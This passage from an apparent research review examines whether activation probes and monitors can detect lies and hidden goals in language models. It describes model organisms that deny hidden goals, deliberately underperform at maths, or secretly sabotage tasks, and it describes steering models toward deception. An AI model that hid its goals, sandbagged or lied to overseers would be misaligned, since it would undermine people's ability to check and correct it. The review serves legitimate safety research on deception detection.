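The corrected probe transferred poorly in the instruction study. When the researchers trained it on one category of instruction and tested it on another, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss. When they trained and tested it on the same category, it averaged 0.68 and 0.65. These scores are for the corrected probe alone, so we can't tell whether the correction caused the poor transfer or whether the models represent each kind of conflict differently. The low scores within categories could also reflect smaller training sets.

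Differences of means also change with the prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed them for the same behaviors with seven types of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average for steering.

Among the studies described so far, Al Zami and colleagues come closest to making this comparison for deception. Their persona direction, a difference of means, transferred better than ordinary probes in three of four models. But they built it from different examples than the probes, so the advantage may have come from the data and not from leaving out the correction. A direct test would compute directions with and without the correction from the same lies, choose the amount of shrinkage without using the test data, and score both directions on kinds of lies missing from the training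 set.

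## How well do pooled readouts detect lies and hidden goals?

Probes that read whole activations catch most lies that a model is instructed to tell. Early probes did poorly on models trained to hide a goal, but newer ones reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on most such models and 0.997 on one. The newer probes train on far more data and read more tokens and layers, and researchers can't yet fully separate the effects of these changes. For detecting hidden goals, the probability that the model itself assigns to admitting a lie works about as well.

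### Apollo Research's probes

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study from the safety lab Apollo Research. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two datasets. One contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The other contained factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, a design that Natarajan and colleagues later varied to build their 16 probes. To score a new answer, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply the probe to one layer at every token of the answer and average the results.

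The tests included a trading agent that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", partly because the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive.

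Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code had set the probe's threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average scores of whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-playing answers that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. It didn't change the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

### Combining layers

Apollo's probe reads a single layer, whereas Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combined all the layers in *Aggregate and conquer*. They fitted a predictor to each layer and extracted the directions that most affected its output. They then projected the activations onto all these directions and fed the results into a second predictor. They tested this on hallucinations, harmful content and untruthful text rather than on a model's own lies. The table gives their accuracies on hallucinations for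 Llama-3.1-8B, with logistic regression in both stages.

| Test | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers to questions | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Other hallucinations, using directions from the first test | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| Whether a text contains any hallucination | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Which of six kinds of hallucination a question invites | 67.9% | 66.7% |

The largest gain, 10.8 percentage points, came when directions learned from one kind of hallucination were tested on others. It shrank to 1.7 points when Beaglehole and colleagues used a nonlinear predictor in both stages. The differences in the last two rows are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

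Pooling layers is likely to bring modest gains because all layers write to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers share much of their signal and nuisance variability. As with correlated neurons, a new layer helps only through the part of its activity that the other layers don't already predict.

### Early probes on hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They built the organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form. It mentions the assumption in its written reasoning but not in its answers.

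The researchers trained a new detector for each organism. The table compares median scores on these organisms with scores on lies that the same base models told when instructed to lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
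| Did-You-Lie probe | Activation at the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still carried a signal, but its balanced accuracies understate it because the threshold again allowed false alarms on only 1% of ordinary chat. If scores follow bell curves and honest answers score like ordinary chat, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only 8.5% of lies at that threshold, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best possible threshold would raise it to 0.68.

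Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to build the gender organisms. The Apollo-style probe scored 0.50 there too, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even in a model without the special training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the organisms' training caused its drop on the organisms. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They concluded that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, and suggested trying probes that read several layers.

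### The FIBS dataset

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported much better results on seven of the same organisms. The team trained probes to detect responses that contain a knowing falsehood, which is a statement that the model asserts but believes is false, even if it is actually true. Misleading statements that the model believes don't count, and neither does an intention to deceive without a statement it believes is false.

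The hard part is to establish what a model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for a fact, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states the fact when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it.
- The model does well on training data that it could only have learned by absorbing the fact.

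The researchers call a falsehood contextual if the conversation alone is enough to show that it is false, and introspective if it isn't. A model's denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because the same words could be true from another model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, since one set of labels works for every competent model. The researchers therefore trained probes on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes also detected introspective ones.

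Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, half of them with a knowing falsehood. About three quarters take an existing example and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The model's last reply is then either "Yes" or "No", which gives four combinations:

| Earlier answer | Last reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Honest |
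| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | Honest |

If the four combinations of earlier answer and last word are equally common, neither one alone predicts the label. This is the same problem as detecting false reports from separate signals for truth and assertion, which no linear readout can solve without a unit that mixes the two. Linear probes still had an average AUROC of 0.925 on held-out FIBS transcripts, which suggests that the models' activations contain such mixed signals.

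The rest of the dataset includes deception games, lies told under pressure and assistants that misreport what a tool returned. The researchers balanced the labels for length and estimate that 0.74% of them are wrong. Most of the transcripts are artificial, only 5.5% contain written reasoning, and nearly all come from models other than the ones they probed.

### Four probes that read more and more

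All four probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The linear probe fits a separate set of weights to each layer and averages the six resulting probabilities. The nonlinear probe does the same with a small neural network in place of each weighted sum. Both read only the token at the end of the last reply.

The other two probes use all six layers together and every token of the last question and reply. One is based on the covariance of activations across those tokens. The other, called the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information first between tokens and then between layers.

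The next table gives the number of fitted values for the largest Qwen model and three sets of AUROCs. The held-out scores for the linear and nonlinear probes are averages over single layers, so they understate how well the combined probes perform.

| Probe | Fitted values | Held-out FIBS | Sabotage by Kimi K3 | Hidden goals (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25,000 | 0.925 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
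| Nonlinear | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Covariance | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Axial | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The sabotage column comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent secretly carries out a second task. When the largest Qwen model was the agent, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

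### How the covariance probe works

The covariance probe is the closest of the four to a population method, because it uses the way activations vary together. At token t, it joins the six layers' activations into one long list and uses learned weights to compress this to 64 numbers, g_t. If ḡ is the average of g_t over the n tokens, the covariance is

C = (1/n) × Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ

The probe then moves C a tenth of the way towards a matrix with equal variances and no correlations, the same shrinkage that stabilises covariance-corrected probes. It takes the square root of the resulting matrix and computes 256 learned combinations of its entries. The final score is a weighted sum of these 256 numbers and 64 averages over the tokens.

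Two transcripts can have the same average feature activations but different covariances. Suppose one feature is on when the current claim is false, and another is on when the model asserts the claim rather than quoting it. Each transcript below contains two claims.

| Transcript | First claim | Second claim | Averages | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a falsehood, quotes a truth | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.25 |
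| Quotes a falsehood, asserts a truth | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 |

A probe that only averages these features over tokens can't distinguish the transcripts, but the sign of the covariance does. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, which introduced this type of probe, gives a similar example from biology. Some proteins bind to RNA only where a certain sequence sits on a loop, and averages can't show whether the sequence and the loop coincide. In Goodfire's tests on a model of DNA, covariances predicted several kinds of genomic activity much better than averages did.

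This covariance, C, describes how activations vary across the tokens of one transcript, while the Σ in the formula for d-prime describes variation between prompts. A covariance-corrected probe uses Σ to cancel noise, but this probe uses C as evidence about the label. Because C is computed from products of activations, the probe isn't a linear readout, and linear Fisher information doesn't limit it.

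The scores also don't show how much the covariance contributes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the version that includes the averages as well, and the averages alone might account for most of its accuracy.

### The same denial, once false and once true

The researchers tested the probes on hidden goals using seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and an eighth they trained themselves. When the eighth organism's instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about graphics processors towards an invented company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. Another organism, which has no such goal, gives the same denial truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts shows which model is lying. The axial probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

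A detector trained by comparing two models may learn to tell the models apart rather than to detect deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found an extreme case with detectors that read only text. The detectors caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

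Hollinsworth and colleagues also made the comparison within each organism, which removes this risk. They asked each one about its own goal and about goals it doesn't have. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the replies "Yes" and "No". Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything that affects both equally, such as the topic.

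The table gives AUROCs and the share of lies the axial probe catches when it flags at most 2% of honest denials. The self-report column ranks denials without a probe, using the probability the model assigns to saying it was untruthful relative to saying it was truthful.

| What the model hides | Linear | Covariance | Axial | Self-report | Lies caught by axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
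| Deflecting requests that could harm animals | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praising Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming that the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming that the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
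| Underperforming at maths in English | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The Bird Labs result, 0.997 before rounding, is the best of the eight and far from typical. If an auditor used a probe with the median recall on 1,000 denials, of which 20 were lies, the probe would catch about 8 lies and could flag up to 20 honest denials. The auditor would also have to guess the goal beforehand, because the probe classifies a particular denial as true or false and doesn't identify the goal.

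The self-report score is also a pooled linear readout, because a language model computes the log-odds of one next token over another as a weighted sum of its normalised final activations. For the gender organisms, these built-in weights work much better than any of the trained probes. The activations therefore contained the information, and the probes' lower scores on those organisms must come from the weights they learned or from the layers and tokens they used.

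The probes also detected falsehoods that no researcher had trained into a model. Several Chinese models sometimes repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive political questions and sometimes answer truthfully. All four probes separated the two kinds of answer with AUROCs of at least 0.98, except in the smallest model.

### Where did the gains come from?

The amount of training data is the easiest explanation to test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts and tested how well they detected sabotage by three large models. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full 152,980 raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model. The gain was statistically clear in nine combinations, but in ten of the 12 it was 0.01 or less. One exception was the nonlinear probe on Kimi K3, which gained 0.175.

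The number of families mattered less than the number of transcripts. With the number of transcripts fixed at 15,000 or more, changing the number of families moved the average AUROC by at most 0.015. This is surprising, given how badly probes transferred between kinds of lies in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Many of the 28 families may be similar, because 19 of them add a question about an earlier answer. The researchers ran these tests on sabotage, so the results may not apply to hidden goals.

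Another large dataset gave much worse results. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples at a time. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and combining more kinds of lies didn't help. These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than probes, so the two studies differ in method as well as data.

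Capacity alone explains little of the difference in the probes' performance. The nonlinear probe reads the same activations as the linear probe and has 256 times as many fitted values. It did better than the linear probe on held-out FIBS transcripts but slightly worse on hidden goals. The covariance probe has half as many fitted values as the nonlinear probe but clearly outperformed it on the held-out transcripts and on sabotage by Kimi K3, which suggests that its advantage comes from what it reads.

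However, it reads more tokens and also combines the layers before scoring instead of averaging separate scores. No comparison tests either difference alone. The linear and nonlinear probes may also have been poorly tuned, since their errors were still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* supports reading more tokens, since it reports that pooling over the tokens a model writes gives a more informative representation than any single token, but it isn't about deception.

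The most direct evidence on hidden goals comes from a comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms. For this test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the written reasoning in the transcripts and left out the question about truthfulness.

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie, from the earlier study | 0.75 |
| Linear, one layer and one token, trained on FIBS | 0.74–0.86, depending on the layer |
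| Axial, trained on FIBS | 0.94 |

The gap between the two studies is 0.19. Replacing a single-layer linear probe with the axial probe accounts for 0.09 of the gap if the linear probe uses its best layer, and for all of it if the linear probe uses its worst. In the best-layer comparison, the remaining 0.10 could come from differences in the training data, the choice of questions or the method of reading activations. The researchers didn't separate these effects.

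Even the part of the gain due to the probe may come from the reasoning in these transcripts, which openly mentions the goal and is available to a probe that reads many tokens. Once the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness, all four probes had similar medians, between 0.89 and 0.91. This similarity may arise because the question makes the model gather the relevant information from earlier tokens into the last one, so a probe gains little from reading the others.

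The readout that uses the most activations is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave one the activations from all 64 layers at every token and asked it whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. The oracle did clearly better than the probe on the maths organism and both gender organisms, worse on the one that praises Anthropic researchers, and about the same on the other four.

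### When the model believes what it says

A model that believes its false statement isn't lying, so there is no lie to detect. This may be why every probe did badly on the maths organism. Its reasoning uses phrases such as "I am trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths organism doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when asked about it in a new conversation.

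To test this, they first had the organism answer a maths question, so its poor answer was already in the conversation when it denied underperforming. The axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The poor answer may have cued the model's goal. But it also put evidence against the denial into the text, which made the lie more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the probe detected a hidden belief.

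The Bird Labs organism offers a cleaner test, because changing one line of its instructions switches the goal off. When that line marks the user as a free customer, the organism doesn't promote the company, so its denial of the goal should be honest. At the threshold set for enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. It still tended to score them higher than denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. Some trace of the goal may remain, or the probe may respond partly to the topic.

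A model can also give a wrong explanation for its answer without lying. In one setting that Hopkins and colleagues used, a star marks one option in a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that option and justifies it without mentioning the star. The explanation is not a lie if the part of the computation that produces it has no access to the star's effect. In that case, a detector trained to label it a lie can only learn what such explanations look like.

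Wrong labels cause similar problems in older test sets. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, it disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked answers by Llama 3.3 70B as lies. Labeling errors may partly explain why even probes trained on that test set did only moderately well in experiments by Moustafa and colleagues. Llama's self-reports are also unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters, it falsely confessed in four of its answers.

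Checking beliefs first limits which lies a study can include, because researchers need some other way to detect a lie before they can prove that a model organism is lying. Both studies of hidden goals relied on the organisms' written reasoning and kept only the lies where that reasoning revealed the goal. Neither study shows how well a probe would work on a model whose written reasoning also hides its goal.

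## Does the model use what a decoder can read?

A probe can read a signal accurately even if the signal has no effect on what the model does. Neuroscientists raise the same objection to their own decoders, and some have proposed measuring only the information that an animal both has and acts on. Researchers who study language models can also change the activations and see whether the output changes. In one such test on Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could hardly predict a spontaneous lie from the activations at the end of the prompt, yet directions taken from that point worked best for making the model lie or stop lying.

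### Information for whom?

Some cells in the heart fire faster when a person runs. A researcher could estimate running speed from their firing rate, but it would be odd to say that the heart encodes running speed. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, asks why the same kind of correlation should count as a code when the cells are in the brain.

In the blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette argues that only an outside observer can decode neural activity, because learning how the activity corresponds to a stimulus requires seeing both, and the brain has access only to the activity. György Buzsáki, another neuroscientist, makes the same argument in *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World*, a 2022 article for Scientific American.

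A researcher who trains a probe to detect lies is an outside observer of this kind, with access to both the model's activations and labels for lies. The model's later layers don't have these labels. They multiply the activations by weights learned in the model's training, and the result may not depend on the direction that the probe found.

Part of the criticism applies less to language models. Brette (2018) also objects in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that a one-way chain from stimulus to code to response misdescribes brain cells, because they constantly influence one another. But on his blog, he describes deep networks as algorithmic, unlike brains. Some neuroscientists also reject the wider criticism. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) argue in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* that Buzsáki is too pessimistic about connecting psychology with the brain.

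A signal can be informative even if the system doesn't use it. A fitness watch estimates effort from heart rate, although heart cells don't control how fast someone runs. But fear also raises heart rate, which makes the estimate wrong. A lie detector that reads a by-product of lying could fail in the same way. If the model needs the signal to produce the lie, a lie without the signal is less likely.

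### Information that is present and used

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose counting only the information that an animal acts on. In their example, an animal has to go left when it sees a green light and right when it sees a blue one. An experimenter records two features of its brain activity, r₁ and r₂. The invented numbers below show how the experimenter could decode both the colour and the choice from these features even though the animal does not use the colour.

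| Colour | r₁ | r₂ | Sum | r₁ − r₂ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Left |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 3 | +1 | Right |
| Blue | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 | Left |
| Blue | 4 | 3 | 7 | +1 | Right |

A decoder can always read the colour from the sum and the choice from the difference. But the animal's choice depends on the difference, which is unrelated to the colour, so the animal is right only half the time.

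To detect this, we have to compare the decoder with the animal's behavior on each trial. Panzeri and colleagues define intersection information, in its simplest form, as the share of trials on which the decoder gets the stimulus right and the animal also makes the right choice. If the decoder's successes are unrelated to the animal's, this share is the product of their success rates. In the table it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the chance level.

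The measure could also be applied to a language model that sometimes lies under threat. Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts contain a threat, and a probe on the model's activations correctly detects whether a threat is present in 900 of them. In 800 prompts, the model's behavior matches the situation, so it lies if there is a threat and is honest if there isn't. If the probe's signal is unrelated to the behavior, we expect the probe to be right and the behavior to match in 720 prompts. If we instead find 790, the behavior matches in 88% of the prompts that the probe reads correctly and in only 10% of those it misreads. When the probe is wrong, the model usually behaves as if the probe's reading were true, as we would expect if the model used the signal.

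Most deception probes can't be scored for intersection information as they stand. Researchers usually train them to predict whether the model lied, so their AUROC measures only information about the choice. Intersection information also requires a stimulus, such as the threat. If the probe reads the end of the prompt, each trial must use a different prompt.

Newer versions of the measure use Shannon information. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* gives the definition

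II = min[SI(C; {S, R}), SI(S; {C, R})]

where S is the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share. The second is the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share. If the response is independent of the stimulus, II is zero. *MINT*, a software toolbox for neuroscientists, includes the same kind of measure for whole populations of cells.

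Even a high value doesn't prove that the brain uses a signal. The signal may be a copy of an unrecorded one that the brain uses instead. Panzeri and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the timing of firing in the touch cortex predicted where the pole was and how the mouse responded. The experimenters then used light to make the cells fire when no pole was there. Controlling the firing rate was enough to make mice report a pole, and adding information in the timing didn't improve the illusion. The mice seemed to get nothing from the timing that the rate didn't already provide, even though the timing was decodable.

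### A belief that lies along a curve

The most detailed comparison of reading and steering in a language model concerns an unusually simple belief. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the smallest Llama 3.2 model (one billion parameters) long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that curve, so the model had estimated the curve's mean and standard deviation from the list. Sarfati and colleagues call these estimates beliefs, and they could set the beliefs to any value by choosing the numbers, much as an experimenter sets the direction of a reach.

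With the standard deviation fixed at 100 and the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 around a mean of 500 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. However, the beliefs about the mean and the standard deviation are not fully separate, since adding a step along one curve to a step along the other doesn't give the right activation for every combination of the two.

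The beliefs also interact over time. In one test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's estimate of the mean soon caught up, but its estimate of the spread first rose and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value.

To read the mean, Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish nine values (300, 350 and so on up to 700). The classifier has a separate list of weights w_μ for each mean μ. It computes the score

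score for μ = w_μᵀx

for an activation x and picks the mean with the highest score. Its accuracy was 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. Lists of weights for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the weights for one mean from those for the means on either side.

Each direction is useful only for nearby means. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The probes therefore resemble a population of motor cortex cells with different preferred directions, but the researchers built the probes, and the model may contain no such units.

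Sarfati and colleagues distinguish the curve on which the activations lie from the probe directions used to read them. The curve shows the activation when the model infers a particular mean. The probe weights show which differences between activations separate that mean from others. The curve and the weights can have quite different shapes, for much the same reason that a filter can differ from a pattern. In this model, a few directions accounted for most of the variation among the probe weights at the last layer, although the activations were strongly curved.

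### Steering in a straight line

The curve matters when researchers try to change the belief. The usual method is to add a difference of means. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

x′ = x + ½(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀)

The model's predictions moved towards 500, but their spread became much larger than 100. When the researchers instead moved the activation along a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between, the predictions reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

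This side effect could arise, for example, if a model represented the mean as an angle around a circle and its certainty as the distance from the centre. Full certainty in a mean of 0° would be the point (1, 0), and full certainty in a mean of 90° would be (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them, (0.5, 0.5), has the intended angle of 45° but is only 0.71 from the centre, so moving the model there would also make it less certain. Moving along the circle of radius 1 would change only the angle.

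Steering with the probe weights gave a similar result. Adding the difference between the weights for 700 and 300 widened the spread, while steering along a direction that changed gradually from one probe to the next kept it roughly constant, at least for means between 300 and 500.

The steering experiment with averages changed the last layer, where the only remaining step is to convert the activation into probabilities for the next token. It shows that the output depends on the shape of the curve, but not that earlier layers compute with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave stronger evidence that earlier layers do, by intervening on character counts in early layers. We also don't know whether less numerical beliefs, such as whether someone is testing the model, lie along curves. Sarfati and colleagues point out that such beliefs are much harder to vary smoothly.

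An independent reproduction in May 2026 confirmed the curves and the advantage of steering along them. It also confirmed that the probes vary smoothly and transfer only to nearby means, but it did not reproduce one figure, which showed how well the weights for one mean can be estimated from the others. The cosine similarity between estimated and trained weights was much lower than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with their published code. The probes were otherwise nearly identical, so the published code may be missing a step from the original analysis.

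Another result depended on how the probes were trained. With AdamW, a common algorithm for adjusting weights, both studies found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the probe weights rose from layer to layer and dropped at the last one. With a different algorithm, L-BFGS, the drop disappeared and a few dimensions were enough at every layer. The model and its activations were the same, so the pattern came at least partly from the probes. Counting "deception dimensions" from probe weights would have the same problem.

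### Lies told on instruction and without it

A deployed model that deceives its users usually does so without being told to, but most deception probes are trained on instructed lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact, which a user then asked about. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to invent something false (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous version, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive. GPT-4.1 Mini judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

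Luikham trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the end of the prompt or during the answer.

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, during the answer | Instructed, during the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous, during the answer | Instructed, during the answer | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous, during the answer | Spontaneous, during the answer | 0.93 | 0.98 |
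| Instructed, end of the prompt | Spontaneous, during the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Spontaneous, end of the prompt | Spontaneous, end of the prompt | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed ones. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and much weaker when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed answers recognised 99.5% of the honest spontaneous answers, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious instructed lies. The difference could also come from the labels, since instructed examples were labelled by their instructions and the probe could learn to recognise the instructions.

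A decoder can score high during the answer without access to anything hidden. The prompt states the true fact, so someone who reads the prompt and the answer can usually spot the deception, as the judge had to.

Luikham then steered the model with difference-of-means directions, adding them at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote. The directions that worked best came from the end of the prompt, where the probe for spontaneous lies had performed close to chance. The next table shows the judge's deception scores, from 0 to 100, for spontaneous prompts.

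| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Away from deception, instructed direction | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Away from deception, spontaneous direction | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Towards deception, instructed direction | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Towards deception, spontaneous direction | 45.9 | 87.8 |

Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better than spontaneous ones. This is clearest for fabrication. When the model was told to be honest, the instructed direction raised its fabrication score from 0 to 78.3, and the spontaneous direction to only 22.4. But for omission on spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect when steering either way.

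Fabrication was rare on spontaneous prompts, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer. Steering away from deception made 28 of these 29 answers (96.6%) honest with the instructed direction and 25 (86.2%) with the spontaneous one. A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance. Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest on average, so about a third of the effect doesn't depend on a special direction. This fits the earlier evidence that noise changes deceptive recommendations more easily than honest ones.

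The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were partly aligned during the answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the end of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. Directions that are almost perpendicular can therefore both steer the model, although Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 and steered at earlier layers.

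When a direction controls lying but a probe at the same token can't predict it, the model's activations may naturally vary very little along that direction. A probe would find almost nothing to read there, but a researcher who pushes the activation much further than usual could still change the answer. Panzeri and colleagues warn about this in brains, where experimentally imposed patterns may never occur naturally and can make a signal seem more important than it is.

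The comparison is also not entirely fair to the probes, because they used logistic regression at layer 35, while the steering vectors were differences of means from earlier layers. The results come from one model, and the judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. But Luikham points to a similar result on a different question. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that shows whether a model knows about a subject is perpendicular to the one that makes it refuse to answer.

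### What exact interventions can and can't settle

In a language model, a researcher can set any group of units to exact values at one layer and token, leave the rest alone, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. Experimenters have much less control over a brain. Light or electrical stimulation usually shifts the activity of many cells at once, and the result also depends on what the cells were already doing.

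This makes it possible to test a probe without pushing activations to extreme values. Let w be the probe's weights, δ the difference between the average activations for lies and honest answers, and t the score the probe gives to a real lie on a similar prompt. We can replace an honest answer's activation x with

x′ = x + δ(t − wᵀx)/(wᵀδ)

The new score is exactly t, and the activation has moved in the direction in which lies differ from honest answers, rather than along the probe's weights. If the model now lies more often than it does after a random change of the same size, this is evidence that the model uses the signal. Repeating this with scores from many real cases, each weighted by how often it occurs, would give the interventional version of intersection information that Panzeri and colleagues recommend.

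A negative result is harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered with help from the other side, but it didn't recover in time when they silenced both sides. Similarly, after researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model sometimes take over some of its work. Removing one deception direction might therefore leave the lies unchanged even if the model normally uses that direction, especially since Boxo and colleagues could still detect deception after deleting many probe directions.

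A positive result can also mislead, because a change in behavior doesn't show what the signal represents. When Anthropic steered a feature for risky code, the model searched for passwords less, partly because the steering made it refuse the task. Results can depend on the procedure as well. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, gives different results depending on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

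Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what a component is supposed to do and what should change if that is true. For example, if a direction represents that the model's last statement was false, pushing the activation along that direction after a true answer should make the model more likely to say "No" when asked whether it answered truthfully. The model should still give the correct fact in a new conversation. If the direction represents evasive wording instead, the push should change the style of the reply more than the model's answer about whether it was truthful.
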